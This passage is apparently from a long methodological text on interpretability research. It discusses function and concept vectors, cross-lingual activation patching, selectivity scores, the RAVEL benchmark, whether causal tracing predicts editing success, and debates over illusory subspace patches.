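| Opposites, open-ended; past tense, open-ended | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Opposites, multiple-choice; past tense, multiple-choice | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Opposites, open-ended; past tense, multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
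| Opposites, multiple-choice; past tense, open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A head's score is the rank correlation between the "same concept" column and that head's similarities. Head B, which groups the prompts by concept, scores 1, while Head A, which groups them by format, scores −0.5. Summing the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

The study used seven concepts, three formats (open-ended questions in English and in French, and multiple-choice questions in English) and four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The five heads with the largest causal effects and the five with the highest similarity scores did not overlap in any model. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question were very similar even for different concepts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90. For the same concept, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts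 were nearly perpendicular. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, though they kept some information about the format.

Function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word, like the open-ended prompts, instead of a letter. The type of answer requested therefore doesn't explain the difference between the formats.

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors contain no concept information that a linear method could read in the same way across formats, but the cosine similarities alone don't establish this. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a concept part of length 1 and a format part of length 3, with all the parts perpendicular. Two vectors with the same format and different concepts then have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Two with the same concept and different formats have a similarity of 0.1, even though their concept parts are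 identical. Subtracting each format's average vector from the vectors in that format would show whether a shared concept part exists.

Their own patching results suggest that the heads' output in one format can be useful in another. Moving a single head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 23 percentage points. Three of the five heads with the largest effects in this experiment were also among the five behind the function vector, and none were among the five behind the concept vector. Patching in the opposite direction changed the probability by at most 2 points.

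The steering experiment shows what the format part does. Each prompt mixes examples of two tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word and translating it into French, then ends with a new word. Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B tends to translate. Opiełka and colleagues add a vector for opposites to the residual stream at the last token and record which tokens become more likely. For "salty", the probability of "sweet" is 2% before steering.

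| Vector | Format it came from | Largest increases in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Open-ended English | "sweet", 56 points |
| Function | Open-ended French | "su", 31 points; "dou", 27 points |
| Function | Multiple choice | Opening bracket, 53 points |
| Concept | Open-ended English | "sweet", 49 points |
| Concept | Open-ended French | "sweet", 54 points |
| Concept | Multiple choice | "sweet", 35 points |

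The tokens "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", and the bracket begins an answer such as "(b)". The function vector therefore carries both the task and the form of answer the original prompts called for. Results over 100 prompts for each concept were similar but less clear. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched and often lost it when they didn't, especially with multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects.

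Some of this consistency is expected, because the researchers selected the concept heads for it, using the same three formats. In a more independent test, the prompts gave examples of opposites in Spanish, and concept vectors from English prompts made the Spanish opposite more likely, not the English one. But concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they can strengthen a task that is already in the prompt but don't seem able to start one.

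A component can thus cause a behaviour and still be tied to one format. If Opiełka and colleagues had patched only open-ended English prompts, they would have found real causes of the model's answers, but the results would not have shown that the heads' outputs depend on the format. Conversely, a head whose output stays the same across formats may have little effect on what the model does, as may a property that a probe can read in every format. Researchers need to test causal effect and invariance separately and report both.

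### Numbers as digits and as words

A transfer test for a single neuron can be as simple as writing a number differently. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons tuned to the size of a number in the same audit of 17 models in which they ablated language-specific neurons. They used the prompt "The number is" followed by each number from 1 to 40. Some neurons were most active for numbers in the middle of the range, such as 18, and less active for smaller or larger ones. Such a neuron could represent a quantity, or it could just respond to the tokens for a few particular numbers.

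Wu and colleagues chose these neurons using prompts with digits, then repeated the prompts with the numbers spelled out ("seventeen" instead of "17"). If a neuron represents quantity, its activations should rise and fall together in both formats. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation between the two sets of activations was 0.59 to 0.70. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.96.

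The random neurons used for comparison had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, so a correlation of 0.60 is much less impressive than it would look alone. Random neurons may score well above zero because other things also change with the number in both formats. For instance, small numbers are more common in text, and most numbers above 20 take more tokens to spell out. The margin over random neurons was large in the Phi models but modest in Ministral-8B. In the Qwen models, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.64, and most were below 0.55. The evidence that these neurons represent quantity is therefore good for some model families but weak for Qwen.

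Choosing and testing a component on the same prompts can also make it look more selective than it is. Wu and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to one concept, such as Paris, and measured selectivity with $d'$, the difference in average activation with and without the concept, in standard deviations. In a representative model, the best neurons had a $d'$ of about 6 on the sentences used to find them and about 2 on new sentences. For several concepts, the result on new sentences was worse than for made-up concepts with no real meaning.

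With only a few sentences for each concept, the search had picked some neurons that separated the concepts by luck. A $d'$ of 2 is still a clear difference, so the neurons may be somewhat selective, but much less than the first result suggests. Testing on new sentences in the same template corrects for this luck, but the result may still depend on the template, so a researcher also needs to hold out whole templates and formats.

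### The same concept in different languages

Translation changes nearly every word but keeps the content, so it is one of the strictest transfer tests. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) uses it to examine whether a model represents a concept such as "book" separately from the language of the word.

They gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five example translations followed by a new word. One prompt asked for "book" to be translated from German to Italian, and another asked for "lemon" to be translated from French to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the German–Italian prompt into the same layer of the French–Chinese prompt. The model's answer depended on the layer:

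| Layer patched | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Patching the last token's activation in the early layers changes nothing. In layers 12 to 16, the activation carries the output language but not yet the concept to translate, so a patch there can change the language alone. In later layers, it carries both.

This doesn't settle how the model represents the concept. It may have one representation of "book" for all languages, or a separate one for each language along with a way to translate between each pair. To tell these apart, Dumas and colleagues patched at the last token of the word to be translated instead of the end of the prompt. They took the activations for "book" from five prompts with different input and output languages and averaged them. If each activation is the sum of a shared concept part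 $z_C$ and a part for the language, $z_{\ell_i}$, then the average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} (z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging leaves the concept part intact and blends the language parts. If the model had only separate representations for each language, the average would mix five different representations, and the translation should get worse.

When the activation for "lemon" was replaced with an average of activations for "book" across languages, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than when the patch came from a single prompt. Averaging several prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so noise reduction alone does not explain the improvement. Averaging across languages also helped in five other models, including Llama 2 70B.

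The five input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the model had to answer in Chinese. One of the five prompts therefore contained the correct answer, and some of the improvement could have come from that prompt. Leaving out Chinese would settle the question. In a related experiment, the model wrote definitions of the patched concept. The French definitions avoid the problem because none of the source prompts used French. Averages across languages gave definitions there that were about as good as those from ordinary prompts. The case for shared representations is therefore strong for simple, mostly concrete words, but Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts that exist in only some languages, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

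Factual recall may work differently from translation. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall by Fierro and colleagues, which found that the concept reaches the last token before the language does. The measured overlap between languages also depends on how features are ranked. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) compared SAE features for spatial reasoning across languages and found some shared features when ranking them by how often they were active, but far fewer when ranking them by causal influence on the answer. As with function and concept vectors, a component can respond in two languages but affect the output in only one.

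To test across languages, a researcher can repeat the earlier patch from the Colosseum to the Louvre with an Italian source prompt, "Il materiale principale del Colosseo è" ("The main material of the Colosseum is"). If the model then completes the English prompt about the Louvre's city with "Rome", the patched activation identifies the landmark in a form that the model can use in English. Completing it with "Roma" would mean that the activation also carries the output language.

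## Confirming the claim by ablation and editing

A component can respond to the Colosseum's location in every wording, format and language and still contribute nothing to the model's answer. To show that the model relies on the component, a researcher has to ablate it or edit it so that the model answers differently. Besides making "Rome" less likely, the intervention should affect the fact however the prompt is worded, leave other knowledge almost unchanged, and do both better than the same intervention on comparable components.

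### A results table and a selectivity score

The table below uses invented numbers and has a row for each of these requirements. Each entry is the percentage by which the model's logit difference (the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer) shrinks when the researcher replaces the component's output with its average.

| Prompts | Example | Fact component | Template component | Random components, average |
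|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target fact | "The Colosseum is in the city of" | 60 | 60 | 4 |
| Its paraphrases | "Tourists visit the Colosseum in the city of" | 54 | 12 | 4 |
| Other facts, same template | "The Louvre is in the city of" | 6 | 57 | 4 |
| Other facts, same subject | "The main building material of the Colosseum is" | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Unrelated grammar | "The keys on the cabinet" ("are" or "is") | 3 | 5 | 3 |

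The two components look equally important when tested only on the target fact, but the paraphrases and the Louvre prompt show that one of them supports the template.

To turn a column into a single score, first subtract the random average from each entry, which gives the excess effect $e$ for that row. The selectivity score is then

$$S = \min(e_{\text{target}},\, e_{\text{paraphrase}}) - \max(|e_{\text{template}}|,\, |e_{\text{subject}}|,\, |e_{\text{grammar}}|)$$

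The score is 50 − 6 = 44 for the fact component and 8 − 53 = −45 for the template component. A component that the model depends on for everything, with a loss of 60 in every row, scores 56 − 57 = −1.

The score uses the worst control row because an average could hide a serious failure. Suppose a component supports everything the model knows about the Colosseum, so ablating it removes 60% in the first, second and fourth rows and no more than random in the others. Averaging the three control rows would give it a fairly good score of 37, but the formula gives −1. The formula takes absolute values so that side effects in either direction count, as in the search for single-fact neurons.

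The random components should match the chosen one in type, layer and typical output size. The researcher can calculate $S$ for each of them too. If the chosen component beats all 19 random ones, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20, provided that the test prompts were not used in the search.

The same rows can test an edit. The answers in the first two should change to the new answer, and the rest should stay the same. The synonym and symmetry tests by Niu and colleagues would add more rows.

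### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalized the requirement to leave other facts about a subject unchanged. Their benchmark covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Each has at least four attributes, such as a city's country, continent, language and time zone.

Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain direction encodes a city's continent. The researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and copies the activation along that direction into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". If the researcher is right, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". Applying the same patch to "People in Paris speak" should leave "French" unchanged. The Tokyo sentence doesn't ask about a continent, so the patch is unlikely to copy over an answer the model had already computed.

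For an attribute $A$, let $E$ be the original entity and $E'$ the entity that supplies the patch. The benchmark has three scores:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = P(\text{answer about } A \text{ becomes } A_{E'})$$

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \text{average over other attributes } B \text{ of } P(\text{answer about } B \text{ stays } B_E)$$

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\right]$$

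If a patch changes the continent in 80% of cases (its Cause score) and preserves the other attributes in 70% (its Iso score), its Disentangle score is the average, 75%. On prompts the model answers correctly, an intervention that does nothing gets about 50%, because its Cause score is near 0% and its Iso score is near 100%. A score around 50% is therefore not evidence that a method has isolated anything.

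Huang and colleagues compared eight methods on Llama 2 7B, patching the residual stream at the entity's last token. They tested each method on new entities with familiar templates and on new templates with familiar entities.

| Method | How it chooses what to patch | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | Copies the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal component analysis | Directions of greatest variation, selected by a probe | 39.5% | 39.1% |
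| Sparse autoencoder | Features selected by a probe | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | Directions that a probe needs to predict the attribute | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neuron mask | Neurons that change the attribute | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task neuron mask | The same, with a penalty for changing other attributes | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Learned directions that change the attribute | 56.5% | 57.3% |
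| Multi-task DAS | The same, with a penalty for changing other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

DAS uses gradient descent to find directions that produce the intended new answer when exchanged between prompts. Adding a penalty for changing other answers raised its score by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 on new templates. This suggests that a search for directions that change one answer will tend to find ones that change others too. Huang and colleagues reported each method's score at the layer that did best on the test data, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

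They also found that the attributes separate gradually across layers. For a city's country, multi-task DAS reached a fairly high Cause score by layer 8, but its Iso score was only about 0.5 there and rose to 0.8 by layer 16. A researcher who measured only whether the country changed could have reported a location eight layers too early.

All five methods that train on labels or intended answers had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude. The first failure may not be a fault, since changing Paris's country to Japan could reasonably change its language to Japanese. Latitude doesn't imply longitude in this way, although both answers are numbers.

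Later studies give mixed support for these methods. *MIB* (2025), which introduced the benchmark with fixed counterfactuals, tested them on city attributes in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. DAS at its best layer scored 83–85% for continent, 64–67% for country and 70% for language. Copying the whole activation scored 53–62%. Sparse autoencoder features were usually no better than plain neurons.

*SAEBench* (2025) adapted RAVEL to compare sparse autoencoders and reported a Disentangle score of 0.87 for multi-task DAS combined with a mask, as a target for the autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluated one autoencoder on this benchmark five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.001 for the Disentangle score and 0.019 for the Cause score, so two single-run Cause scores need to differ by about 0.075 before the difference means much. Chanin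 could not check whether RAVEL measures an autoencoder's true quality, because that requires a synthetic model with known features and RAVEL needs a real language model.

Training choices can also favour changing the target attribute over preserving the others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses multi-task DAS to find a direction for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, and samples prompts about language five times as often as prompts about the other five attributes. Reporting Cause and Iso separately shows whether such a direction scores well by changing the target or by preserving the rest.

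### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers often treat a successful edit as confirmation that they found the right location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing 652 CounterFact facts in GPT-J and then editing each one with ROME at nine layers. If tracing finds the place to edit, edits should work better at layers where the fact has a larger tracing effect.

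They measured an edit's success by how much of the possible increase in the new, false answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

For tracing, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at any token, as a fraction of the probability lost to noise. They then used linear regression to predict the rewrite score from the edited layer, the tracing effect, or both. They treated the layer as a categorical variable, so the regression could fit a separate average for each layer.

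| Predictors | Share of variance explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Edited layer | 0.947 |
| Both, with their interaction | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, tracing adds almost nothing to predicting edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

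These figures need caution because ROME nearly always worked. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so much of the 0.947 probably reflects failures at that layer, and little variation was left for tracing to explain.

Hase and colleagues partly answer this objection with further experiments. They designed four variants of the editing problem, some of which resemble tracing more closely than inserting a false fact does.

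| Variant | Prompt | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Produce the answer that the model gave when noise hid the subject |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make the right answer less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make the right answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noise added to the subject | Make the right answer more likely |

They tried ROME, ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and a method related to ROME that spreads the edit over several layers. Across these combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Although this left much of the variance unexplained, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Fact forcing, the variant closest to tracing, showed the clearest link, but choosing an early or middle layer for every fact still worked better than following the tracing results. Results were similar with GPT-2 XL, another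 dataset and other measures of success, so the finding is unlikely to be peculiar to the main experiment.

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, while an editing experiment shows where a change can best alter the answer, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. These places can differ because the residual stream is a sum of contributions from different layers. Suppose earlier layers make the logit of "Rome" 6 points higher than that of "Paris". An edit that adds 10 points to "Paris" in a later layer will change the answer, even if that layer originally contributed nothing. The edit's success shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that the fact was there.

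Editing research still often starts with localization. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes causal tracing as a standard first step and notes that mainstream methods edit early MLP layers. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) finds that the same layer is best for editing most facts, even though their content differs. This fits the strong effect of layer in the regression and suggests that the best layer depends more on the model and the editing method than on where each fact is stored.

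### Random components with equally good edits

An edit can also succeed equally well at components chosen at random. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Wang and Veitch used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then steered them along the average difference between true and false answers. This edit worked much better at the selected heads than at random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in the selected heads.

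However, the selection and the steering both used differences between the same activations, so the method may have favoured the selected heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across the model, but editing random sets often did too. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five were as effective as the full fine-tuning, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

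The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still differ from the others. The experiment covers only one model and one broad behaviour, which may be easier than a single fact to induce from many places. It does show that random components need the same optimization as the chosen one, because tuning an edit for the candidate layer and applying it unchanged elsewhere will favour the candidate.

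### How a patch can activate a dormant pathway

Patching a single direction can mislead more subtly. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use for the task.

Suppose an MLP's activation has two coordinates. The first differs between landmarks but does not affect later parts of the model. The second would make "Rome" more likely if it were positive, but it is always zero on ordinary prompts. The Colosseum prompt gives the activation (2, 0) and the Louvre prompt gives (−2, 0). This MLP does not affect which city the model predicts, because the only coordinate that can influence the output is zero in both runs.

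A researcher now patches from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The patch replaces the amount of $v$ in the Louvre activation and leaves the perpendicular part alone:

$$(-2, 0) + \left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}} - \frac{-2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)v = (-2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)$$

The second coordinate is now 2, so the model becomes more likely to answer "Rome". None of the simpler patches has this effect:

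| What the researcher patches | Resulting activation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (2, 0) | None |
| Second coordinate | (−2, 0) | None |
| Whole activation | (2, 0) | None |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 2) | "Rome" becomes more likely |

The diagonal combines a disconnected direction, which distinguishes the prompts but can't affect the output, with a dormant direction, which can affect the output but doesn't distinguish the prompts. DAS can find such combinations because it searches for any direction that produces the intended answer.

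Real MLPs have many disconnected directions, which are directions in activation space that don't affect the output. Popular transformers have about four times as many MLP neurons as residual stream dimensions, so the matrix that maps the activations back to the residual stream must send at least three quarters of the activation dimensions to zero.

### The effect in real models

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the person who receives something. The prompts in each pair differed only in the order of two names in the opening clause, such as "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". They used DAS to find two directions in layer 8 that encode this order, one in the MLP and one in the residual stream. The table gives the fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit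 on average.

| Patched in layer 8 | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

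The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that cannot influence the output is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all its effect under the same test, so patching a direction can also find something the model uses. The researchers still found a direction with a strong effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a direction can succeed in an MLP without depending on anything the MLP learned.

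Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. The conference version of their paper describes 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, drawn from eight relations. For each pair, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP that would change one answer to the other. The patches often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

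A dormant pathway could also explain why edits work in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. ROME changes an MLP's output matrix from $W$ to $W + ab^\top$, which adds the vector $a$ to the output, scaled by how much of $b$ is in the activation. Patching one direction also adds a multiple of a fixed vector. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every such patch, an edit of this form produces the same MLP output at the patched token. Conversely, they could closely approximate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 with an intervention on a single direction. Without its disconnected part, that intervention had rewrite scores below 0.001.

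### Objections to calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next matrix ignores, so a genuine direction can have a disconnected part. Losing some of the effect when that part is removed therefore doesn't prove that the direction is illusory.

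A small network from the original paper supports this. It turns an input $x$ into three values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the third value carries the input to the output. Patching the third value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changed the output from 1 to 5. With the disconnected part of this direction removed, patching raised the output only to 1.8, so the direction seemed to fail the test even though everyone agrees it is genuine.

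This result depends on the length of the remaining direction. Patching normally uses a direction of length 1, but the calculation leaves the remaining part shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues say that the original code did rescale and that this would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic shows that rescaling makes it smaller. The network can't be used to show that the test works either, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also gives 5 after rescaling. The general point about disconnected parts still stands, but this example is weak evidence against the results in real models.

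The reply also objects that the MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of answers. A percentage fall in the logit difference can exaggerate a tiny change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. In GPT-2 small, however, the odds in favour of the right name are normally about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference would reduce them to roughly 6 to 1. That is a substantial change for one component, although it rarely reverses the answer.

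Their objection to the factual experiment is more convincing. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so DAS only needed to find a direction that makes the model return one particular answer, and that direction may not work for any other fact. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. The conference version, which lists Geiger as an author, also states that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The name-order results don't have this weakness, because they come from prompts not used in training.

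Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a mechanism. The MLP could contain two genuine signals about name order that normally cancel, and patching one direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think such cancelling pairs are unlikely to exist in every MLP between two communicating components. The success with random weights supports their view. Either way, the patch does not show that the MLP as a whole contributes to the answer in an ordinary run.

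### Testing the intervention as well as the prompts

The name-order prompts contained the same words in the same template and differed in only one respect. The error came from the patch, so a better contrast pair would not have prevented it. Matched prompts remove confounds in the input, such as wording, length or the answer word, but they don't correct faults in the intervention. The random components in the results table are therefore as important as the extra rows of prompts, because an optimized patch might pass every row and still work just as well in layers unrelated to the fact.

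To test a direction that seems to carry the Colosseum's location, a researcher can compare three patches: the direction itself, the direction without its disconnected part, and the whole component. If only the first changes the answer, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation. If patching the whole component also works, the component probably carries relevant information, but the model may still use a different direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no parallel path can bypass a direction, and confirming the result with evidence about which components write to the direction and read from it.

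The researcher should also check whether the patched activation resembles any that the model produces on ordinary text. In the two-coordinate example, the second value was always 0 before the patch and 2 afterwards. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) argues that such departures are sometimes harmless but can activate hidden pathways and so undermine claims about the model's natural mechanism. The researcher should therefore investigate an unusual activation further rather than treat it as proof of an error.

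More flexible searches need stricter controls. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a researcher who may use any nonlinear map can match any model to any algorithm. In its experiments on models with random weights, swapping activations through such maps produced the predicted answer more than 80% of the time. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model shows how much success the search can produce on its own. If the copy does nearly as well on new facts, the result is evidence of what the intervention can make a model do, but not of where the trained model recalls that the Colosseum is in Rome.
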